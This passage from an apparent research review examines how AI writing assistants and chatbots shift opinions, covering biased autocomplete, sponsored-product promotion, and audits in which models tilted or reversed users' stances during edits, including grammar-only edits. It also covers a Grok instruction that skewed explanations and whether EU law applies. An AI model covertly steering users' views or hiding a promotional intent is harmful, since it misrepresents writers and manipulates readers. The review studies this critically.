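These experiments can't show whether autocomplete or a persuasive chatbot changes opinions more. Autocomplete shifted opinions by about half a point on a scale from one to five, or 12.5% of the scale's range. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a similar shift for AI, 12.9 points out of 100, immediately after the conversations they later followed up. The similarity means very little because people use a five-point scale differently from a 100-point one, and the experiments covered different issues in different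 countries. The chatbots also had instructions to persuade, and people gave the conversation their full attention, whereas the writers were busy with another task. To rank the two, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot or a writing assistant, using the same model, issue, exposure time and survey.

Even that would not show which matters more outside the laboratory. Both chatbot papers question whether people will hold long political conversations with AI without being paid. Autocomplete can influence people without such conversations, because it appears in messages they are already writing.

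Hiding an influence doesn't automatically make it stronger. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it without restrictions. When the products were labeled as sponsored and people were told about the promotion, 55.5% still chose one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the figure dropped to 40.7%, perhaps because the chatbot had to promote the products less forcefully.

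Awareness of political bias may protect people better against a chatbot than against autocomplete. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus view among economists, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. This seems to conflict with the failure of the autocomplete warnings. One possible reason is that people can discount a chatbot's message as the chatbot's opinion, while a suggestion that someone like P7 has accepted, edited and illustrated from experience seems like their own.

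### How long the effects last

Nobody has measured whether an attitude shift from biased autocomplete lasts for weeks. Evidence from chatbots is mixed and concerns different kinds of influence.

In the case closest to latent persuasion, the AI does not try to persuade. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think without recommending anything. Others read fixed AI-generated considerations. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests and away from social ones by d = 0.37 to 0.51. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. This is consistent with an effect that depends on what is fresh in people's minds, as biased scanning does.

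The effects of deliberate persuasion last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot that argued about moral questions still had an effect after two weeks, though only about 45 people contributed to that result. In the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In a 2026 study, the AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

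For people who use an assistant every day, the long-run effect depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next session. If each session moves a person by *s* and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next one begins, the total levels off at *s*/(1 − *r*). That is about 1.1 times one session's effect if a tenth remains, and ten times if nine tenths remain. Shifts would probably shrink as the assistant repeated the same arguments, so the second figure is an upper limit at best. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of weekly conversations in which people discussed one topic with a chatbot for four weeks, could help to estimate such a pattern, but autocomplete would need its own study.

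### Remedies that researchers have tested

No remedy has yet reduced the attitude shift from a biased writing assistant. Those that have shown some success affected how people used suggestions.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 149 people in India and the United States wrote short texts with an AI assistant on subjects such as a favorite food. Some first saw a chart of how GPT-4o had answered 15 questions about values. Across the three versions of this treatment, the assistant's share of the text was 20% lower on average than in the untreated group. The effect was statistically significant only for people who saw the chart without first answering the questions themselves. They took 24% of their text from the assistant, compared with 36% in the untreated group. Showing people how their own values compared with the assistant's did not reduce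 their reliance further. Most suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked as a general reminder to be careful.

The experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's texts resembled AI suggestions most closely when the AI supplied a complete answer, and less closely when it supplied an outline. The researchers also built a display that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the suggestion. In a small follow-up, participants used it to decide when to rephrase. The display might increase the AI's influence on opinions, because someone who rewords a borrowed argument until the similarity score drops has done more work on the argument and may feel more committed to it.

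If the trouble begins with interrupted thinking, an obvious remedy is to write a draft before seeing suggestions. In the gun-regulation experiment by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, people wrote first and showed no detectable shift in attitude. This is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that saw suggestions first. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) likewise had all 198 participants draft emails before receiving AI feedback, so neither study tested whether the order mattered.

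Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students drafted a proposal before the experiment started, and in 59 of 129 cases they reported using AI for the draft. Most had used it to improve the writing, but some had it generate ideas or whole passages.

### Advice that still needs testing

*Reactive Writers* recommends showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or stance would appear less often and in a sidebar, and the software would offer several alternatives and indicate how each would change the text. The design follows sensibly from the three steps, but the researchers did not build or test it. Several alternatives would also help little if they all favored the same side.

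*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends showing suggestions only when the writer asks for them. Its evidence concerns people's sense of owning their text, which was still lower than when they wrote alone. Some participants in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* similarly wanted suggestions only when they were stuck. That would prevent the interruption P7 experienced, but writers would then ask for help mainly when they had few ideas, which may be when a slanted suggestion influences them most.

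## Ordinary AI editing: audits, reader studies and a model of spread

In the attitude experiments, researchers instructed the assistants to favor one side. People more often ask a writing assistant for modest edits, such as making a draft clearer or livelier. Three 2026 papers show how ordinary models change text in response to such requests, and one also shows how readers respond. None of them measured whether the writers' own attitudes changed, so they can't demonstrate latent persuasion by themselves.

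### Edits that should preserve the meaning

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. The models either improved posts from Twitter or turned one-sentence arguments into posts. The researchers told them to write clear and concise posts "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn had a similar tool for improving posts, which it withdrew after more than two years.

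To score the opinion in each text, the researchers used five embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human-written texts labeled "in favor" and, separately, for those labeled "against". A new text scored close to 1 if it resembled the favorable average and close to 0 if it resembled the opposing average. The final score combined all five models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, and correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

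Directional bias is a consistent shift of edited texts towards one side. The researchers measured it as the score after editing minus the score before. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favorable to five of the six Twitter topics and less favorable to the sixth, atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

The main analysis left out edited posts that had switched sides, on the assumption that nobody would publish them. But switches were common and mostly went in one direction. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that scored as favorable, and fewer than 1% went the opposite way. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 1%. Some switches seem to come from misread sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about melting ice and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral turned it into a warning about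 the Arctic with a hashtag for climate action.

The researchers also asked the models to state an opinion on each topic. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias (0.41 squared). On atheism, the models stated favorable opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction, which auditors would miss if they only asked models for their opinions.

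No human readers checked whether the edited posts expressed stronger views, and the scores may partly reflect enthusiasm. In one example, a voter asked Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails but promised to vote for her. The edited version made the same promise more cheerfully, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Gemma 3 12B also shifted posts in favor of both Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a positive tone than a political leaning. When the researchers added ideological instructions to the prompt, the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the scores respond to stance, but they could also respond to tone.

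### Light edits and heavy reliance

AI editing can change an argument even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had received expert feedback on a first draft and then written a second. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts with the same feedback, to compare each AI revision with the student's own.

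The students made small changes that moved their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but they persisted when the models were told to make minimal edits or fix only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, changing it to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

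The feedback probably doesn't explain the result. It covered content as well as grammar, which could have led to larger changes, but it generally made the shifts smaller. A bigger problem is that these measurements capture style as well as stance. For example, even minimal edits removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which makes an essay less personal without changing its conclusion. The claim that the edits favored self-driving cars is based on examples, not a count.

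Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which participants could use as much as they liked. Among people who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 20%, for instance, would rise to about 34%.

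Participants were randomly assigned but chose how much to rely on the model, so this comparison could be biased. People without a firm opinion may have let it write more. Comparing all 55 people with the control group would have avoided this problem. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

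For its third part, on professional judgments, the researchers compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They chose papers with one human review and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. The paper's abstract gives the gap in scores as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, differences between papers can't explain the gap, though reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't.

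### What readers infer about the writer

A change in the text matters more if readers notice it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but writers changed it only 23% of the time. Reactive writers similarly keep text that seems acceptable. In 63% of cases, participants preferred the AI version to their own.

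Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. On 100-point scales, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 23.4 points more informative. The changes were smaller but still present when the model had a full paragraph to work from. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme.

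This seems to conflict with the neutral essays about money. One possible reason is that the models in the British study always received the writer's position, whereas someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness may not state one. Models may strengthen a position when given one and hedge otherwise, but neither study tested this.

In a further experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading paragraphs about them. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and undetectable when it had changed this little. In a separate game, 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a writer, and they gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more.

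Röttger and colleagues conclude that these effects come specifically from AI that distorts perceptions. But they also found that AI changed perceptions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Weak paragraphs are easy to improve, so better writing could produce the same pattern. Either way, readers moved towards the side the writer had chosen. Unlike a bias towards one side, these effects could largely cancel out in the average opinion if supporters and opponents of a proposal used AI equally, even though both sides would look more extreme.

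The researchers also tested remedies. Telling 669 writers how AI tends to change their text had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI text, much as warnings had failed with autocomplete. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and automatically selecting the one predicted to be closest to the writer's stance cut the effect by 55%. But the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that adopted this method would risk making its product less popular.

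### Whether small tilts add up

If many people use the same biased model, each reader may see a slightly tilted post and then write one that the model tilts again. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with an extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model in which people repeatedly average their original view with the opinions they see around them. Opinions range from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and person *i* updates theirs in each round:

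*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is the person's innate view, and λ is the weight they keep giving it (their stubbornness). *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of neighbor *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. The function *f* represents AI editing, and its simplest form is *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where *m* is between 0 and 1. The AI's neutral point, ν, is the one opinion that editing leaves unchanged, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull towards it. The AI therefore acts like an extra neighbor who influences everyone and whose opinion stays fixed at ν.

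Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with *m* = 0.9 and ν = 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. If λ = 0.2, everyone's opinion after the first round is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. The next posts start from 0.54 and the AI tilts them again, so opinion rises to about 0.569, then 0.590, in ever smaller steps. It levels off when *x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8(0.9*x* + 0.1), which gives *x* ≈ 0.643.

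The total rise is about 0.14, nearly three times the effect of one edit. If λ = 0.8, the same calculation gives a rise of only about 0.01:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Final opinion | Total rise | Rise as a multiple of one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.643 | 0.143 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.565 | 0.065 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.531 | 0.031 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.012 | 0.2 |

When everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential overall, the multiple is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)). It exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) > λ, which in this example requires λ to be below about 0.47. As λ approaches zero, everyone ends up close to the AI's neutral point, however weak the tilt is.

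The researchers also estimated *f* from Gemma's edits and ran simulations on a network of about 81,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the eventual shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias from a single round of editing.

The connections in this network are real, but the researchers assigned the opinions, the stubbornness and the use of AI. The size of the effect depends heavily on λ, which no one has measured on a platform where AI edits the posts. The simulated AI users have every post edited, while real users write some posts themselves and reject some edits. The model also treats the score of an edited post as the opinion that readers perceive, and assumes that they move towards it as they would towards an unedited post. The reader experiments give these assumptions some support, but they tested single paragraphs by strangers, not repeated exposure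 to friends' posts.

The simple form of *f* also pulls everyone towards one point, so it can't represent an assistant that makes both sides look more extreme, as in the British study. The model doesn't include any direct effect on the attitude of the person who accepts the edit, like the one in the biased autocomplete experiments. Such an effect could make the overall shift larger.

### AI mediation that reduces division

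Some AI tools help people with different views keep talking. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied 711 people in the United States who discussed political topics in small chat groups and could change groups after each of four rounds. Some wrote without help, some received GPT-4o suggestions that argued firmly for their own position, and some received suggestions that acknowledged the other members' views and looked for common ground.

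The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between people's opinions and those of others in their group. With the common-ground suggestions, it fell by an average of 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, a significant reduction compared with the group without AI. The self-centered suggestions had no detectable effect on segregation, though the groups' average opinions moved further apart than they did without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during the session, so the reduction came mainly from people with different views staying together. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked people to follow the common-ground approach without AI suggestions, which had no detectable effect on segregation.

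Huq and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which an AI mediator combined the views of small groups into shared statements and increased agreement. Simply showing people each other's opinions did not have the same effect.

These tools worked because researchers designed them to help people cooperate, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary "improve my post" button would do. A discussion could also become less divided while its average opinion shifts in one direction. In the worked example, each edit shrinks the difference between any two posts by a tenth while moving both towards the AI's side.

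### How one instruction tilted Grok

A platform's instructions to its AI can also make the output favor one side. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed the feature from instructions that X has published and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. GPT-5.4 then classified Grok's 1,170 statements by stance. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points.

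They then removed each of X's four content guidelines in turn. One instructed the model to remain objective and give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. The guideline, which doesn't mention abortion, may have had this effect because Grok's training data presents pro-choice views as mainstream, but the experiment didn't test this.

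The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic, and the researchers did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion. The case still complicates the idea that an influence is manipulative only if someone hides it intentionally. X published the guideline's wording, and whoever wrote it may not have been thinking about abortion, but few users would guess how it affects an explanation of an abortion post.

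### Whether EU law has a gap

The University of Oxford announced the findings of Tsirtsis and colleagues in *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, which says that current rules do not yet address this kind of influence. In their paper, the researchers argue that biased editing is legal in the European Union (EU). They examine several parts of the EU's AI Act, which they describe as not yet in force, but do not discuss Article 5, which bans certain manipulative techniques.

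That description is out of date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 and most other rules since August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Of the AI Act provisions that Tsirtsis and colleagues discuss, only those for systems intended to influence elections or voting have yet to take effect.

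Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The Commission's guidelines on the bans help to interpret these conditions, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the bans can apply even if nobody intended to deceive, so an accidental bias is not automatically exempt. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason and emotion but explains the system's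 objectives and how it works. An assistant with a hidden instruction to favor one side does not give that explanation.

The harm condition is harder to meet. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by another law firm, Arthur Cox, significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, emphasizes health and financial interests. A slightly more favorable opinion of gun control is not obviously any of these harms, or even a change in behavior. The guidelines also consider scale and cumulative effects, which could matter if small tilts add up across a network. But systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the ban.

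The Oxford researchers are therefore probably right that ordinary biased editing is legal, but their claim that existing rules are "powerless" goes too far. Article 5 could already apply to an assistant that covertly steered people towards a ruinous investment or away from medical treatment.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would count biased edits as such a risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But the law lists harm to civic discourse separately, so the edited posts may not have to be false. Even if biased edits did count, the duty would cover an editing tool built into X or LinkedIn but not one in an ordinary word processor.
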